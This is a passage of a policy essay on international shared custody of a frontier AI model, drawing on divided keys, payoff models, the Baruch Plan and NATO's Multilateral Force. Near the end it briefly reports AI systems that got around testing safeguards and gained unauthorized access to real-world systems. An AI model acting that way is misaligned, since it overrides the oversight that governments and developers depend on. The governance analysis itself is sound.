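Seats would give outside countries more power if they came with part of the key. The founders could make the master key the sum of two random numbers. They would split one number into nine shares among themselves, with any six enough to recover it, and split the other among three outside countries, say Brazil, India and Nigeria, any two of which could recover it. The founders would then need at least two outsiders' agreement to open the model, and the outsiders couldn't open it alone. If every holder independently had a 10% chance of refusing, refusals would block access 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% if only the founders held shares. That seems a small drawback, although a founder might win two outsiders' consent by offering them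 aid or chips.

Citizens' assemblies would include people whom governments represent poorly. The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a three-stage global process (Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*). AI companies would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do. Then people would debate the answers online. Finally, national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global one. Landemore notes that Meta has already run online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. The result of the process would carry moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court could enforce it.

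An assembly could reasonably help decide which uses of a shared model to forbid, including uses against members' own citizens, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to shut the model down immediately. The forum post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that diagnosing a technical failure takes specialized knowledge, and that giving an assembly the necessary details could be dangerous.

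Expiry dates give outsiders a chance to bargain again, but outsiders can waste it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it still hasn't taken effect. MacAskill's draft has no penalty for missing its deadline for permanent arrangements. It could transfer, say, five percentage points of equity from the founders to outsiders for every year of delay. That would give the founders a reason to negotiate without cutting off any hospital's access to the model in the meantime.

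Audits would supply the evidence needed to test each version of the cartel charge. Inspectors from non-member countries could compare prices with running costs, check why the licensing office had rejected applicants, and search the encrypted log for one government's requests about another's citizens. Nuclear inspections fall mostly on countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI treaty would have to focus inspections on its members instead, since they would have the most to hide.

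Releasing older models would give outsiders something that nobody could take back. The founders could agree to publish each model two years after its first use unless six of them voted that it was still too dangerous. At the current pace, open-weight models would usually have overtaken it by then, so publishing it would add little risk but also little benefit. If the project had banned outside training, the old model might be the best that anyone could download. Its release would then matter much more to outsiders, but members would also have a stronger reason to keep postponing it, as the holders of smallpox did with the destruction of their stocks. Requiring two of the three outside key holders to approve every postponement would make repeated delays harder.

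## Why companies and governments would give up sole control

Shared custody can begin only if a company or government that controls a leading model agrees to give up part of that control. Nobody outside the United States can easily force the American companies that have the best models to do this, so each party would need a reason to agree.

### What a company would gain and lose

The most obvious reason for a company to refuse is money. Anthropic went public on November 19 and ended the day valued at roughly $1.75 trillion. If MacAskill's project bought the company at that price and the founding countries paid in proportion to their equity, the United States would owe $910 billion, roughly what it spends on its armed forces in a year. Each of the other eight founding countries would owe about $33 billion, or an eighth of New Zealand's annual output. Hiring Anthropic to train models would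 be cheaper, but the project would own the results, so the company would give up the profits from its best models in exchange for a fee.

Anthropic's directors could probably defend a deal to share custody of its models. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. If the deal amounted to selling nearly all of the company's assets, it would normally need a majority of the votes, and seven insiders hold 50.1%. Shareholders could still sue over the price. The directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would find such a deal harder to defend, because they would have to argue that sharing a model benefited shareholders in the long run.

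Companies would also risk breaking antitrust law if they set up joint custody among themselves. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers would have a better case if the companies could block the release of one another's models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could include an exemption in the law implementing a custody treaty, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a law.

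In return, governments could offer a company money for larger training runs, help against foreign spies, and protection from lawsuits if a model caused a disaster. A company that expected the government to take over its models might also prefer a contract with nine governments. The June order against Anthropic made that expectation more realistic.

So far, though, the companies have an option that requires them to give up less control. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes plans from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and they want a single US-led body to set standards and restrict access to dangerous models. Anthropic's Amodei would let a federal agency block a release outright. Under all these plans, the company keeps the weights. The agreement President Trump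 reached with executives in September was looser still, focusing mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Washington's reasons to share

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill lists several inducements for the United States, including cost sharing. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, in which case the other founders' 15% would bring in $150 billion. But American companies can raise large sums without foreign governments. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share offering alone. Comsat also raised the money for its satellites easily, and Washington's gains from Intelsat were largely diplomatic.

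The need to attract talent is a better inducement. Foreign researchers might not want to help one country dominate the rest, and MacAskill thinks some of the best Americans might also be reluctant to work for a government project or accept the strict security it would need. The June order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two best models, so companies that rely on foreign staff have reason to prefer an international arrangement to a national one.

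A joint project could also secure the supply of chips. Members could give the project priority for new chips and persuade the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to expand. They could also persuade ASML to expand, the Dutch company that alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Washington can get some of this cooperation without sharing a model. The Netherlands, for example, joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply coalition, in mid-2026 (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026).

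MacAskill also lists threats that other countries could make if the United States went ahead alone.

| Threat | What weakens it |
|---|---|
| Withhold lithography machines and other chipmaking equipment | Chipmakers keep the machines they have, and ASML depends on American parts |
| Supply China instead | Suppliers would be arming the rival of their main military ally |
| Forbid citizens to work on American AI | Washington could offer the researchers residence or citizenship |
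| Close markets to American AI | Local hospitals and companies would lose the best models |
| Build a rival project | The other G7 countries had about 7% as many top-end chips as the United States in October 2025 |
| Attack data centers | The attacker would risk war with a nuclear power |

Withholding lithography machines is the most serious of these threats, but it would work slowly. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have, and most of the machines that make advanced AI chips are in Taiwan. ASML could do damage faster by withdrawing the engineers and spare parts that keep the machines running. That would hurt Taiwan and ASML's other customers as well as the United States, which could retaliate by cutting off the light sources that ASML makes in California. The Dutch government would be more likely to risk this if Japan, Germany and South Korea acted with it. MacAskill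 therefore suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington.

He admits many of these threats seem unlikely today. But he expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close and that they could lose all power to whoever builds it first. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most decisions. He understates what the United States would give up. Under his rule for the key, any six founders could open the model without American consent, and their leaders would have access to switches that could turn off the data centers.

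Washington might also think it could get better terms by waiting. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, use part of its lead to work on safety when necessary, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that this plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence. It also assumes that Washington could then intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable losses, and would still care about safety once it had won. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States.

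### What allies and China would get

Equity is a weak reason for an ally to become a founder. Germany would have to pay for its founder's share of about 1.9%, but as an outside country in good standing it could get roughly 0.08% for free and buy more when the project sold shares. As a founder, it would also have computers on its own soil, hold part of the key and perhaps be able to help block a major decision.

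The June shutdown showed allies how little control they have over their access to American models. *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* (Aerdts, 2026), a Dutch minister's reply to questions from parliament, confirms that Dutch and European users lost access because of a domestic American decision, with no European say and no appeal. But the first reaction in the Dutch parliament was to seek independence. On June 16, four days after the order, *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* (Klos and Dassen, 2026) proposed that the government work with European partners on the computing power, research and talent needed for frontier models, but did not ask for a share in an American model.

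A joint project would give allies partial control of the best model, whereas building a rival would probably take years and give them full control of a weaker one. But joining would require them to stop their own companies from training comparable models without approval. If the project collapsed five years later, they could be further behind than when they joined.

The bargain is worse for China. MacAskill would invite it to join after the founders, with the right to share in profits and buy the advanced chips that American export controls now restrict. In exchange, China would stop training frontier models independently. Even if it bought the whole 23% on offer and nobody else outside the founding group could vote, it would have about a quarter of the votes and no part of the key. That isn't enough to block a major decision alone. China has also already founded an organization in Shanghai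 that doesn't require it to give up any models.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor public statements that would suggest such a race, and they think American companies and officials have promoted much of the story. If they're right, a project meant to end the race by getting decisively ahead could start one instead.

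### When sharing beats racing

A simple example shows how a lead and the fear of accidents affect the choice. Suppose two states can either race for AGI or build it together. AGI is worth 100 points, and a state that loses the race gets nothing. An accident costs each state 100 points. A joint project can take its time, so it has only a 5% chance of an accident. The expected payoffs for the leading state are:

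Racing: (1 − r) × 100p − 100r

Sharing: 0.95 × 100q − 5

Here r is the chance of an accident in a race, p is the leader's chance of winning if there is no accident, and q is the leader's share of the joint project.

| Leader's chance of winning | Chance of an accident in a race | Payoff from racing | Payoff from an even split | Smallest share worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20 | 42.5 | 26% |
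| 90% | 20% | 52 | 42.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 40% | 14 | 42.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 80.5 | 42.5 | 90% |

Evenly matched states should share control, but a leader with a 90% chance of winning the race should refuse an even split unless it greatly fears an accident. If the risk of an accident is 20%, the leader should hold out for a share of at least 60%. The other state's expected payoff from that race would be −12, so it should accept almost any terms. At the same risk, the United States should accept the 52% share that MacAskill proposes for it only if it thinks its chance of winning is below about 80%.

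These calculations are based on leaders' beliefs, which may be wrong. A president who thinks a race is no more dangerous than a joint project is in the last row. In September, as companies called for a slowdown, Trump played down the risk, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). Better evidence of danger could therefore do more to persuade leaders to accept shared custody than a better voting rule would.

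Sharing is also vulnerable to cheating. Suppose two evenly matched states agree to an even split, but one secretly races, which gives it a 90% chance of winning and a 20% risk of an accident. It then expects 52 points instead of 42.5, and its partner expects −12. If inspectors catch the cheating early, both states return to an open race worth 20 points each. A state therefore does better by keeping the agreement if the chance of getting caught is above about 30%.

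The numbers are invented, and losing may be much worse than getting nothing. If a government expected to be dominated after losing and valued that at −50, its expected payoff when a partner cheated would fall to −48. It would gain more from a joint project than from an open race, but it would also have more to lose if a partner cheated.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States has offered to share a decisive technology before. In March 1946 the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other governments would have a warning and still have plants of their own. MacAskill's plan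 to put half the data centers abroad would work in much the same way.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch added a demand for swift punishment of any country that broke the rules, and said no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. In his speech on June 14, 1946, he also said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones after an adequate system of control was working.

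Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out the controls separately, and the Security Council veto would remain.

Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its uranium and industry while only the United States had atomic bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy those bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union was building one, with the help of information that spies had taken from the American project.

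The veto dispute was just as hard to settle. The United States and its friends had a majority in the UN's main bodies, so the Soviet Union expected to lose any vote on whether it had broken the rules unless it had a veto. But a veto would also have let it break the rules and block its own punishment.

The United States exploded two more atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. At the end of December, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin had made the bomb a priority well before Baruch spoke, and he might have refused any plan that let inspectors in.

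Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an international AI monopoly to face some of the same obstacles. If China joined MacAskill's project, it would be in a position like the Soviet Union's in 1946, giving up its own program to a body in which its rivals had most of the votes. Washington could use its 52% to block enforcement against itself, keeping the protection that Baruch wanted to take away from Moscow.

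Governments could reduce the dispute over who goes first by trading small concessions. For example, the United States could put one older model under a divided key while China admitted inspectors to one large data center. If both kept their word, they could move on to a newer model and more sites. Each step would risk less than full disclosure, but some would be irreversible, because inspectors can't forget what they have seen. A gradual exchange might also be too slow. Superhuman AI researchers are perhaps a year away, and one country might build them while the two were still placing older models under shared control.

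### NATO's jointly owned nuclear fleet

In the early 1960s, American officials feared that West Germany would eventually want its own nuclear weapons, as Britain and France had. They offered their allies a Multilateral Force instead. In the version that NATO governments discussed from 1963, the force would have 200 Polaris missiles, eight on each of 25 surface ships. The participating countries would own the ships and missiles jointly. Sailors from at least three countries would crew each ship, so that no government could order it home. Nobody could fire the missiles without American consent.

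From 1964 to 1965, sailors from seven NATO countries served together on an American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, and the mixed crew proved workable. An AI project could likewise staff its data centers with teams from several founding countries, which would make the centers harder to seize quietly.

The governments found it much harder to agree. France was building its own force and did not want to join the fleet. Britain was reluctant to pay and proposed a different arrangement in late 1964. West Germany was the only major ally keen on the plan, and it was ready to pay about 40% of the cost. Other allies disliked the prospect of a fleet that would in effect be German-American, and the Soviet Union objected to giving West Germany any share in nuclear weapons. In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree, and the plan lapsed over the following year.

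The American veto was a large part of the problem. The allies would have paid for missiles they couldn't fire without American consent, while the United States could fire more than a thousand long-range missiles without asking them. Giving up the veto would have removed this objection, but Congress was very unlikely to let West Germany help launch American warheads if the president refused.

NATO settled for consultation when it created the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966, in which allied ministers discuss how the alliance would use nuclear weapons. The allies gained information and some influence, but the United States kept its warheads. US allies could easily end up with a similar deal on AI, in which they see test results and get early access to American models but have no share in their custody.

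MacAskill's plan offers allies more than the Multilateral Force did, because six founders could run the shared model even if the United States objected. That would make the model worth paying for, but the United States has more reason to remove this provision than any other. If it did, the allies would again be helping to pay for a system they couldn't use without American consent.

### What governments asked for in 2026

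Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. Four initiatives that autumn drew support from many governments, but none called for joint custody of a model.

| Initiative | Supporters | Main requests or promises | Nearest thing to shared control |
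|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, common standards, shared incident reports | A possible institution to convene states when models cross set thresholds |
| Kyoto Vision, October | The United States and 16 other countries | New ways to fund science, wider access to AI tools, support for young researchers | None |
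| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, November | Nine governments and nine companies | Common evaluations, incident alerts, protection for whistleblowers | Shutdown mechanisms that developers control |
| Guterres's appeal, November | The UN Secretary-General | A global framework for managing risk within a year | Independent oversight |

The September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), comes closest to shared control. Its signatories ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Convening governments when a model crosses a threshold would let them negotiate, but the developer would still have the weights. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham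 said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

Several of those absentees signed the Paris Declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI among the signatories. Developers promised "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers dangers that appear before release, which testing at the end would miss. But the developer decides when to shut a model down, so other governments gain no protection if a company doesn't want to stop or a government orders it not to.

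At a summit in Barbados on November 23, five weeks before leaving office, António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, including independent oversight. The first steps could be agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The pools could help countries run open-weight models but wouldn't give them any control over the strongest private ones.

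The Kyoto Vision is the only one of the four that the United States backed, and the furthest from shared custody. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes promises to give researchers more access to AI, data and laboratories, and mentions no safety testing. Six of MacAskill's nine founders endorsed it, more than supported either the September call or the Paris Declaration. Allies are evidently willing to join a US-led AI initiative, but this one required very little of the United States.

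### Whether a crisis has to come first

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may be possible only after a disaster. The United States has no incentive to let other countries constrain its AI companies, and China can't accept inspectors who need access to confidential weights and training. A crisis could make the consequences of doing nothing serious enough to change both positions. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, for example, governments that had long known the risks agreed on new safety rules.

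History only partly supports the idea that a crisis would lead governments to give up sole control. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents quickly and the other on helping countries that had them. Neither gave an international body control of a reactor. The atomic bombings of 1945 were a far greater shock, but governments still failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Crises seem more likely to lead to warnings and standards than to make powerful states hand over control.

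The kind of crisis would matter too. An accident that frightened Washington and Beijing equally would make racing less attractive to both, as in the third row of the payoff table. If a terrorist used an open-weight model to cause a pandemic, governments might restrict the publication of weights and leave private models under their current control. If an American company lost control of a model, Washington might take over the company. If one state used AI to dominate others, its victims would want shared custody, but the dominant state would have no reason to agree.

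Smaller incidents have already had some effect. The September call cites AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, and its signatories responded by asking for tests and incident reports. Waiting for something worse is risky because a company might first use AI to automate its own research, and could then have too large a lead to want a bargain.

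Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) favor a more modest approach, in which governments strengthen the weak international institutions that already deal with AI and coordinate them better. This could also help in a crisis because, according to Chatham House, crises usually activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones. The Financial Stability Board, which governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis, grew out of a forum that was already ten years old. An AI institute that had spent years testing models with foreign partners would be a more plausible custodian than an organization founded during an emergency.

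Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have treaties ready to sign, tools for shutting models down, and clear rules on who decides in a crisis. MacAskill says he drafted his treaty for a similar reason, in case some event suddenly makes an international project much more likely. His text would need provisions for the divided key and the kill switches, and rules on who could inspect the contractor, before governments could rely on it in a hurry.
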